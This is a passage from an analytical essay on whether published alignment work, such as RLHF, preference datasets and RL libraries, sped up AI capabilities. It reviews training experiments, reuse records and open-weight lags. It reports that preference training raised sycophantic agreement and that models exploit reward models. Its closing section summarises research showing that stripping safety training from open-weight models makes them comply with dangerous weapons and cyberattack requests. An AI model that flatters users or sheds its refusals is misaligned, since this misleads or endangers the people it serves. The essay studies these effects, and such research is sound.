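Another commenter tried to use Christiano's defence against him, arguing that his work on RLHF was neutral rather than good if other people would have built it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because it advanced capabilities.

Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it would have happened eventually. The commenter's reasoning would also imply that scaling up language models is harmless, since other people would have done that too. Even if nobody else would have built RLHF, one would still have to weigh its harms against its benefits.

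Christiano's answer is logically sound, but it makes the case for RLHF depend on what people did with the extra time. If RLHF arrived two years early, companies had two more years to make money from it and alignment researchers had the same time to build on it. Christiano had hoped that the researchers would develop methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Those methods need many of the same ingredients as RLHF.

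The follow-up work went slowly. Christiano admitted that most of it didn't succeed with GPT-3, and that it needed a model about 100 times larger than he had expected. He thought the best argument against his work's impact was that researchers could have waited for other people to build RLHF and spent the time on something else. *What just happened?* is harsher, claiming that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. If either is right, some of the benefit of developing RLHF early was lost, while any effect on commercial AI remained.

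Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have created an *overhang*, a stock of unused capability that people suddenly discover later. Conjecture objected that using up an overhang is hard to distinguish from discovering new capabilities. The 2026 essay added that people who make the overhang argument tend to assume that another constraint, such as the supply of chips, will slow progress later, and that other safety researchers may be easing that constraint too. An overhang could still offset part of an acceleration, but nobody in the exchange measured how much.

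### Inventing, publishing and releasing

The participants mostly asked whether RLHF had sped up AI. That question combines three things OpenAI did that had different effects: its researchers invented the method, they published it, and the company released a product that used it.

If nobody had invented RLHF, OpenAI would have had to build ChatGPT by imitation, and the davinci models and Sydney offer evidence of how well that would have worked. If OpenAI had invented RLHF but kept it private, it would still have had the method, the code and the people, and could have released ChatGPT on the same day. So even if Habryka was right about the 8–16 weeks and RLHF deserves all the credit, publication may have caused none of the speedup.

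Publication could have helped other companies catch up once they saw ChatGPT succeed, although staff who changed jobs also spread some of the knowledge. It may also have persuaded researchers that the method was practical. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A published success gave them a reason to reconsider, which makes it harder to believe that they were all about to try it anyway.

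The timing suggests that ChatGPT's release did the most to start the rush of investment and competition. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published detailed accounts of RLHF for language models months earlier, without a comparable reaction. Anthropic also had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, but chose not to release it. Investors and rival companies reacted when millions of people could try a chatbot for themselves.

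The historical record can show who knew what, and when and how they learned it, but not when RLHF would have arrived without Christiano's team. Christiano and Habryka therefore relied on their general views of technology. Christiano gave more weight to fundamentals, while Habryka, in Christiano's description, gave more weight to chance.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, is a better example of the effect of publicity. Conjecture reports that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew about it a few years before most of the field. Once it became widely known, companies trained their models to reason this way and capabilities rose significantly. *What just happened?* says that one researcher who knew the trick more than a year early chose not to publicise it, for fear of accelerating AI. But anyone with access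 to a model could use the trick as soon as they heard of it, whereas OpenAI needed five more years of work to turn RLHF into ChatGPT. Keeping the 2017 paper private would therefore have withheld much less of what a competitor needed.

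## Training experiments on what open preference data adds to capability

Researchers can't test how the last decade would have gone without the 2017 paper, but they can train copies of one model on different data and compare their scores. These experiments measure how much a published dataset can help a developer who uses it, but they don't show what the developer would have used otherwise.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

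In 2024, Lambert and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released nearly everything they added, including a copy of each model after every stage of training. They first instruction-tuned the models on about 939,000 prompts, then trained them on preference pairs with DPO. To make the pairs, they collected answers from several models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate them. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model earned a reward only if a program confirmed that its answer was correct, for instance on a maths problem.

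These scores are for the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters. Its published average includes safety, so the table reports safety separately.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
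| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Average of all 11 capability tests | 57.6 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Safety (average of 6 tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Preference training added 5.0 points to the capability average, and the last stage added 0.6. For the 70-billion-parameter model, preference training added 4.4 points and the last stage added 0.1. The gains were 2.7 and 1.0 points for the 405-billion-parameter model, which was tested on a slightly shorter list of tests.

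Nearly two-fifths of the small model's gain from preference training came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat replies. Without AlpacaEval 2, the gain is 3.4 points. A language model had also rated the training pairs, so Tülu 3 may partly have learned to write replies that language models rate highly. This concern applies less to the maths gains, because those answers are either right or wrong.

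Safety fell while capability rose, possibly because GPT-4o had rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. Tülu 3's safety came mostly from the instruction-tuning stage, which included about 111,000 prompts on safety and on requests a model should decline. When Lambert and colleagues left those prompts out, the safety score dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of the other tests dropped by about half a point. By comparison, leaving out the maths data lowered the school maths score by 12 points.

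Small differences in these tables mean little. Repeating the instruction tuning with different random seeds moved the overall average by 0.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The 2.6-point change is more than half of what preference training added at that size.

### OLMo 3 and Rufus-Air

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied the same three stages to a model whose original training text they also published. They report that the version that reasons step by step improved at each stage. Preference training, they say, improved its reasoning beyond what instruction tuning alone could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning.

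Their preference data came from an unusual method called delta learning. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) showed that a model can improve by training on pairs in which even the preferred answer is weak, because it learns from the difference between the two answers. A developer therefore doesn't need expert writers, or even very good models, to make useful pairs. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on about 200,000 such pairs.

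The finished 32-billion-parameter model (version 3.1) scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition where its predecessor, OLMo 2, had scored 0.9. This gain can't be credited to preference data, because nearly everything else changed between the two models, including the base model and the use of long written-out reasoning.

Preference training can also add unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after preference training and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs judged by a GPT model.

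Rufus-Air, the Amazon recipe from September 2026, gives preference data a much smaller part. Its final stage, RLHF, took only prompts from public preference datasets, of which Chang and colleagues considered three:

| Dataset | Pairs | Pairs left after filtering | Average length of preferred answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 439 |
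| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | 79 |

HelpSteer3 had the more varied tasks, but the Skywork reward model couldn't score them reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts that tested exact instructions or tool use failed for a similar reason.

Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF damaged the model's coding and instruction following. Chang and colleagues gave no figures for the damage and didn't test what caused it. Training used neither the labels nor the recorded answers, so the prompts must have been the cause. Almost a third of the pairs had a missing, empty or otherwise broken answer, and conversations that produce broken answers are often confusing themselves. The reward model's scores on such prompts may have been close to noise, and training on noise can make a model drift in ways that hurt skills the prompts don't exercise. This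 is a guess, but it fits their remedy of dropping those pairs and keeping the rest.

On Arena-Hard v2, where another language model compares the model's replies with GPT-4's, RLHF with the filtered prompts raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other tests that Chang and colleagues monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. Earlier stages with no preference data had added 7.3 points on competitive programming and 14.0 on a test of unfamiliar instructions. In this recipe, RLHF mostly improved how the answers read, and the harder skills came from other training stages.

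### Which preference datasets carry the gains

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest comparison, in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They gave two base models the Tülu 3 instruction tuning, then trained separate copies on five open preference datasets with identical settings. The table gives averages over 14 tests.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
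| TuluDPO (from Tülu 3) | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

TuluDPO added three to four points and HelpSteer added less than half a point, so the effect of open preference data depends on the dataset. The effect also varied by skill. On the Llama model, TuluDPO added 10.6 points on competition maths, 9.3 on coding and 7.9 on following exact instructions, but only 1.2 on general knowledge. Code-Preference-Pairs raised the coding score by 12.8 points but lowered the score on a science reasoning test by 9.9, so its average barely changed.

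Many of the labels are doubtful. Djuhera and colleagues checked the pairs with a separate reward model, and its ranking matched the recorded preference only 70–80% of the time in every dataset except the coding one. They then combined the better examples from all five datasets into a mixture that was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on key tests, so careful selection mattered more than size.

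The training recipe matters as well. Lambert and colleagues took an early version of their model, which scored 55.7, and trained it on UltraFeedback with several algorithms and settings. The resulting scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. Only a variant of DPO that corrects for answer length beat the starting score, and only with some settings. A developer who downloaded the same dataset without knowing this could easily have made the model worse.

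They also tried five different language models as the judge that labels the pairs, and the final scores fell within 0.7 points of each other. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, did almost exactly as well as GPT-4o. This weakens the claim that new releases of human labels add capability, because a developer who can't get them can have an open model label the pairs instead. The prompts may be the more valuable part of the data. When Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts of existing public datasets but generated new answers and labels, the new versions worked better than the originals.

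### What the "harmless" labels contain

None of those five datasets is mainly about refusing harmful requests. HH-RLHF does deal with harm, although about 73% of it concerns helpfulness. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the replies that its crowdworkers had marked as the more harmless of two and sorted them by hand:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained why the request was harmful.
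- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the other reply was worse.

A pair of harmful replies can still teach a reward model which reply is worse, as delta learning would predict. But a model instruction-tuned on the preferred replies would be imitating broken or harmful answers nearly 90% of the time. Some of the prompts also weren't hostile. For example, one crowdworker who was supposed to provoke harm asked whether time only flows forward.

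Labels like these seem unlikely to make a model much more capable, and they can make it less useful. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the dataset and found that this could make them refuse harmless questions, more often for some demographic groups than for others. Words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the part of the data about harm, so a model could learn to associate the words themselves with harm.

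### What rankings leave out

A preference label records which answer is better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that this missing information can seriously limit how well a model can be trained, even with unlimited, error-free labels.

In a small example of the kind they use, a model has three methods for solving maths problems but cannot identify in advance which one a problem needs, so training has to select one for all of them. The quick method gets full marks on two problems and none on the third. A specialised trick works only on the third. The careful method checks its work and solves all three, but loses a tenth of the marks for length.

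| | Quick method | Specialised trick | Careful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Problem 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total quality | 2.0 | 1.0 | **2.7** |
| Points from rankings | **4** | 2 | 3 |

The careful method is the best choice, but a labeller who only ranks the answers puts it second every time. Standard RLHF is equivalent to an election in which, with three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. The quick method therefore wins by four points to three, and the model's total quality is 2.0 instead of the 2.7 it would have had with the careful method.

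By the general theorem, every combination of pretrained model and way of learning from preferences has some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable result. The shortfall is a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of methods the model has learned, so a hundred times as many methods makes the guaranteed shortfall ten times as large. This is a worst case, so it doesn't contradict Tülu 3's gains in maths.

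The problem is most serious for reasoning. Labellers tend to mark down going back to check a step because it looks like wasted effort when the first attempt was right, even though checking helps on hard problems. Developers could tell labellers not to penalise checking, but only if they already knew they wanted that behaviour. Zhao and colleagues think instruction tuning and safety training are affected much less. If so, published preference data is a relatively poor way to build the reasoning ability that people worry about most, and collections of problems with checkable answers are a better way.

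The proof treats post-training as choosing among abilities a model already has, and decent evidence supports this view. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning on a single example worked well, and others that found reasoning behaviours already present in base models. The Tülu 3 results also fit, since preference training barely changed general knowledge and the choice of base model mattered more than any later stage. After the same instruction tuning, a Qwen base model that had seen extra mathematics scored 56.4 on MATH, against 31.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Still, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence doesn't show that post-training changes only style.

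Eliciting an ability that a model already has still helps whoever downloads the model. But a preference dataset can add only so much this way, and another method might have elicited the same ability.

### The alignment tax since 2022

The opposite concern is that alignment training reduces capability, a loss called the alignment tax. In Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiments, only models below around 10 billion parameters showed this loss. Tülu 3's smallest model is below that size but gained five points from preference training, so small models don't always lose capability. The data also differed, since Tülu 3's preference ratings didn't reward harmlessness.

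That difference is central to the dispute over whether the tax can be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base version, and that every major AI company uses RLHF because it makes products better. One commenter replied that raters had rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that rewarding only helpfulness would probably have produced a model at least as capable. On this view, rewarding harmlessness still reduces capability, but the gains from rewarding helpfulness hide the loss. The Tülu 3 test without safety data comes closest to checking this directly, and it found no such loss.

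Other experiments have found that alignment training reduces capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models (combining their weights) reduced the loss more than the other remedies did. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training lowered the accuracy of reasoning models on three benchmarks. Training on direct refusals made the models safer than training on SafeChain, a dataset whose examples include reasoning, but it also lowered accuracy more.

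The most likely reason for the conflict is timing. Lambert and colleagues mixed safety examples with the other training data, while the *Safety Tax* experiments added safety training as a separate stage after the model had learned to reason, and that stage included nothing to maintain its reasoning. Even a separate final stage can avoid doing much damage, as Rufus-Air's RLHF did once the prompts had been filtered. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies, including shortening the reasoning in safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

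Some of the disagreement comes from how people define the tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning scores relative to the model just before safety training and counts any rise as zero, so the tax can't be negative however much the training improves scores.

### How much is likely to spill over, by type of data

Preference data about helpfulness and reasoning can plausibly make open-weight models more capable. The best public datasets add roughly three to five points over instruction tuning, mostly in chat, maths and following exact instructions. They are also cheap to use. Lambert and colleagues needed 80 hours of processor time to run DPO on their smallest model, which would cost about $160 at the $2 hourly rate Ettinger and colleagues use for the same kind of chip.

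But most developers didn't need Tülu 3 to get beyond an instruction-tuned model, because Meta had already released its own post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 for anyone to download. Across the capability tests, the finished Tülu 3 models beat Meta's by 1.4, 1.2 and 1.9 points, from the smallest size to the largest. Without AlpacaEval 2, the differences are +0.5, −0.3 and +0.5. By this measure, Tülu 3 gave developers better chat and almost nothing else that they couldn't already download. Meta may also have learned from published alignment work, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of publication as a whole.

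Rufus-Air performed much better than the version that its base model's developer released, scoring 76.9 against 33.6 on following unfamiliar instructions and 65.6 against 50.6 on repairing real software. RLHF contributed little to either gain, because Rufus-Air had reached both levels before that stage began. An open recipe can therefore make an open-weight model more capable, but the parts of this recipe that did so have little to do with alignment.

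Refusal and harmlessness data seem to add nothing to capability when developers mix them with other training, and can reduce it when developers train on them afterwards. The prompts may still add capability if people reuse them for another purpose, as Chang and colleagues did when they used HH-RLHF to improve creative writing.

Safety evaluations are the least studied. Lambert and colleagues published theirs, but used them only to measure their models, and removed overlapping examples from the training data to keep the scores fair. Questions about which requests a model should refuse contain little that would teach maths or coding. A test for dangerous capabilities is more worrying because its questions and answers may contain the knowledge it is meant to detect, but none of these experiments trained a model on one.

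## Records of where open alignment data and code were reused

Technical reports, code repositories and download counts are better evidence of reuse than experimental results, because a dataset can raise scores in an experiment even if no leading developer ever trains on it. This evidence is fairly good for code, because maintainers of software libraries tend to list their users, but much worse for data, because most developers disclose little about what they trained on.

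### From human preferences to maths problems

Reinforcement learning on a large language model takes a lot of engineering. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual system for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as four language models: the model being trained, a reward model, an unchanging copy of the starting model, used to measure how far the trained model has moved from it, and a *critic*, which predicts how well an answer will score. In each round, the model being trained writes answers, the other models score them, and the software updates the model being trained and the critic.

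Large models have to be split across many chips, and the best split for generating answers differs from the best split for updating weights. The software may therefore have to move the whole model between these steps. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this means transferring 140 gigabytes every round, which could take over a third of the round in an existing system. General reinforcement learning software didn't solve the problem because its designers built it for networks of a few hundred megabytes at most. Sheng and colleagues report that their system, HybridFlow, processed 1.5 to 20.6 times as much data per second as earlier RLHF systems.

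None of this engineering depends on human preferences. A developer who wants verifiable rewards, as in the last stage of Tülu 3, can replace the reward model with a program that checks a final answer or runs the model's code against tests. The steps that generate answers and update the weights work as before.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct. The program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the others, so the average is 0.25. In its simplest form, a popular algorithm called GRPO subtracts this average from each score, so the correct answers get 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. If a reward model had scored the same eight answers for politeness, GRPO would subtract the average and update the model in the same way. GRPO also doesn't need a critic, because it uses the group average instead.

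Methods developed for capability training have also been reused for alignment. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a maths model, and Chang and colleagues later used it for RLHF in Rufus-Air. They ran every stage of the recipe, from maths and coding to RLHF, on an adapted copy of Slime, an open library from the group that released their base model.

### Who used the RLHF libraries

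The best-known public libraries also moved from preference training to reasoning training. *OpenRLHF* (2024) presented its library as a response to the challenge of aligning models with human values and intentions. Hugging Face's *TRL* library now offers GRPO alongside DPO and reward modelling. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for models that reason about images as well as text, lists both libraries and verl, the public version of HybridFlow, as RLHF frameworks.

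verl has the most detailed record of use. Sheng and colleagues came mostly from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and introduced it as a tool for RLHF. By early 2025, verl's developers were announcing reasoning models trained with it and giving their scores on AIME, an American competition for school students:

| Model | Announced | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of Doubao-1.5-pro | January 2025 | 70.0 |
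| DAPO, trained from Qwen2.5-32B | March 2025 | 50 |
| VAPO, trained from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | April 2025 | 60.4 |
| Seed-Thinking-v1.5 | April 2025 | 86.7 |

Newer models score far higher, but these results show that people used an RLHF library to build strong reasoning models within months of its release. They don't show that the release was necessary, because all four models came from ByteDance or its collaborators, and ByteDance would have had the code anyway. ByteDance also kept the weights of Doubao and Seed-Thinking private, so those two models didn't add to open-weight capability.

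Other people's projects are better evidence. verl's developers list dozens that use it, including TinyZero, which reproduced one of DeepSeek's reasoning recipes, and Skywork-OR1, a series of open reasoning models. They also report that Mind Lab used verl in December 2025 to train a small set of added weights for a trillion-parameter model on just 64 chips. Groups like this can run such software but would struggle to write it, which puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. The library now also has versions for image generators and robots.

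Larger companies' use of these libraries is harder to assess. verl's developers list Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, Microsoft, Amazon and researchers at Nvidia among its adopters and contributors. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running models quickly, lists Google, ByteDance and Alibaba among OpenRLHF's users. Neither list shows whether a company used the library for its flagship model or for one engineer's experiment.

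There is one clear sign that published code helped a large company. Sheng and colleagues, who developed verl, acknowledge that three earlier RLHF systems, including OpenRLHF and Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner, inspired their design. But they found the existing systems slow and hard to adapt, and rebuilt much of what they needed. A company able to do that would probably have managed without the earlier code, though it might have taken longer.

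It's also debatable how much of this counts as alignment work. Sheng and colleagues mention helpful and harmless AI in their introduction, but the rest of the paper is about speed. Companies wanted RLHF for their products by then, so ByteDance's engineers had commercial reasons to write the library. It is fair to call reasoning training a spillover from the idea of RLHF, but there is little reason to conclude that an alignment funder could have prevented it in 2024 by asking its grantees not to publish.

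### PRM800K and the negative alignment tax

OpenAI released PRM800K in May 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The dataset is a more direct test of the worry about data, because it came from a company's alignment and reasoning researchers and covered mathematics. It contains 800,000 human labels that mark individual steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, in about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Training on such labels is called *process supervision*, while *outcome supervision* uses only the final answer.

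Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. One doubtful step therefore lowers the whole score: a solution with step probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.73, while one with 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4 scores 0.36. They had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the reward model to pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers.

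"Let's Verify Step by Step" argued that process supervision was also safer. A model rewarded only for its final answer may get there by reasoning that nobody would approve of, whereas process supervision rewards steps that a person has endorsed. Since the safer method also performed better, the paper said it had a negative alignment tax, but cautioned that it was unknown whether this would hold outside mathematics.

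Lightman and colleagues showed only that step labels helped a reward model choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use these rewards to train the model that writes the solutions. That training matters most for the capability claim, because a developer who does it gets a better model, not just a better way to pick from nearly two thousand attempts.

In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues used a cheaper way to label the steps of a solution. They had a language model complete the solution several times from each step and counted how often it reached the right answer, since a step that usually leads to the right answer is probably sound. They reported better results with these labels than with PRM800K, but their dataset was larger and was generated with models similar to the ones they tested.

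*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a different result: a model trained on PRM800K's human labels located mistakes better than one trained on a larger set of automatic labels. Yet the team trained its own best reward models on automatic labels that another language model had checked, so it had a substitute for PRM800K.

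Later reasoning models did not need step labels. DeepSeek trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model, largely by rewarding correct final answers, and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a step, get enough reliable labels and stop the model from exploiting the reward. The reasoning stage of Rufus-Air also rewards only final answers. Neither recipe appears to depend on PRM800K.

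PRM800K may have had more influence as an example than as a dataset, by encouraging other groups to work on reasoning sooner, but technical reports can't show that. Its most visible legacy is MATH-500, a benchmark later adopted by developers including DeepSeek. It consists of the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues kept for evaluation when they moved the rest of the test set of MATH, a standard benchmark, into their training data. MATH-500 helped developers measure progress in reasoning, but it didn't supply the training data that produced that progress.

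### What leading open-weight developers disclose

An update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) notes that open-source groups keep releasing datasets, code and recipes for improving RLHF. The developers of the strongest open-weight models rarely make it clear whether they use them. Their 2025 reports vary a lot:

- **Qwen.** Alibaba's team used human preference data to fit a reward model for the last stage of Qwen3, but didn't say where the data came from. It trained the smaller Qwen3 models mainly on the outputs of larger ones.
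- **DeepSeek.** R1's training combined programs that checked answers with reward models for general helpfulness. DeepSeek named no public preference dataset. It then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced while building R1.
- **Moonshot.** For Kimi K2, the company taught the model to judge answers using a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets. It named neither the datasets nor their shares of the mixture.
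- **OpenAI.** For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI said that it used reinforcement learning methods similar to those behind o3, one of its closed models. It gave no list of post-training data.
- **Nvidia.** The company disclosed the most. It trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano partly on HelpSteer3, a public dataset, and released its training software.

Only Moonshot's report is clear evidence that a leading developer used other people's open preference data, and it doesn't show how much the data helped. Nvidia made HelpSteer3 itself, so it would have had the dataset even without publishing it. Because the developers' reports leave out details, there could have been a lot of other reuse or none. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released stronger models, and the methods in their 2025 reports are at least a year old.

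Rufus-Air's instruction-tuning set had 9.01 million examples, all from 17 public datasets. Stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, had written many of the answers. Chang and colleagues also used gpt-oss to filter problems for the maths and coding stages, dropping any it couldn't solve. The recipe used fewer than one HH-RLHF prompt for every hundred instruction-tuning examples.

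Those examples accounted for much of Rufus-Air's performance. After instruction tuning alone, it beat the official release of its base model on the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions and on following instructions, but did worse on graduate-level science questions. If this recipe is typical, the outputs of strong models now contribute much more to open-weight capability than alignment researchers' preference data does. Without HH-RLHF, Chang and colleagues would have lost a convenient set of prompts, but without the other models' answers, they would have had to rebuild most of their first stage.

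### How post-trained models spread

Many people benefit from alignment work without seeing a preference dataset, because they download a model that somebody else has trained. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, to exclude some automated traffic.

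A growing set of intermediaries adapts other developers' models. Some fine-tune a model for a new purpose, and others compress it to run on cheaper hardware. A group called lmstudio-community, which repackages models for home computers, received 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek's own account received 9.6% and Qwen's 4.6%. Unaffiliated individuals accounted for about a third.

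Compressing a chatbot normally preserves both its helpfulness and its refusals, without repeating the alignment training. Other intermediaries remove the refusals. Either way, a single post-trained model can spread the effects of a preference dataset to many more people than would ever train on the dataset. Download counts measure how widely models spread, but they don't identify the data that shaped them. That data has become harder to identify, as models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

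### The lag behind closed models

Where records of reuse are incomplete, the gap between open and closed models might show how much publication helps open-weight developers keep up, if it does. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

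For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which no available model was clearly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

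By the stricter test, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was already at least five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi's lag then grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones. It suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, likely in part because open-weight developers tune their models harder for public tests. Closed companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which makes the true gap larger.

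Even a perfect measurement of the lag between closed and open-weight models wouldn't reveal the effect of publishing alignment work, because closed developers read the same papers. Bengio and colleagues note that closed developers frequently adopt techniques developed in open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open-source research. If the lag is four months and published alignment work brought both kinds of model forward by three months, the lag would also have been four months without publication. If publication instead helped only open-weight developers, and only by one month, the lag would have been five months without it. An observer who sees a lag of four months can't tell these cases apart.

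Changes over time don't establish a link between the lag and data disclosure either. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag seems to have grown while developers were disclosing less about their data. But the increase is smaller than the difference between Epoch AI's two ways of measuring the lag, and most downloads in 2022 were of small models for classifying or searching text, whose makers had less to withhold.

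A gap of this size can also arise without any difference in access to alignment research. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5 two days apart. Epoch AI scores them at 140.8 and 150.0, a difference of about 9 points, although the margin of error for gpt-oss is wide. OpenAI had the same unpublished training knowledge for both models, but it used about 13 times as much computing power for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's rough estimates, and it chose which model's weights to publish.

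## Tests of how well safeguards survive tampering

The claim that publishing alignment work makes a model's safeguards easier to remove depends on whether removing them requires knowing how the developer trained the model to refuse. Tests on open-weight models suggest that it mostly doesn't.

### Why refusals come off easily

Safety training comes after a language model has acquired most of its knowledge. It uses far less data than the earlier training and mainly teaches the model which requests to decline, so a model that refuses to discuss poisons still has whatever it learned about them. Someone who wants answers only has to change the model's behaviour again, which takes much less work than teaching it toxicology.

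People can also weaken safeguards by accident. A company that trains a downloaded model on its own documents may weaken the model's refusals, probably because nothing in the new training rewards the model for keeping them.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured models' knowledge separately from their compliance with dangerous requests. It tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion), each with and without its safeguards. The compliance test used openly dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The knowledge test used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that cover related science but are harmless in themselves, so even a model with safeguards will answer them.

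With their safeguards in place, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, although the 70-billion-parameter model complied much more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to up to 95% but barely changed the models' knowledge scores.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimated how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its knowledge score by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. They call the difference in this estimate between the intact and the altered model the *safety gap*. Knowledge scores ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The estimates for these two models would be 0.03 and 0.04 if both complied with 5% of requests, and 0.52 and 0.81 if both complied with 95%. Tests of only the intact models would therefore show almost no trend with size, but the safety gap widens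 because larger models have more knowledge to share once they stop refusing.

The estimate is rough. Guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so a model that only guessed but complied with 95% of requests would still score 0.24. The method also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. One of their two ways of removing safeguards lowered scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, but the other left them almost unchanged.

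### Tampering with 21 models

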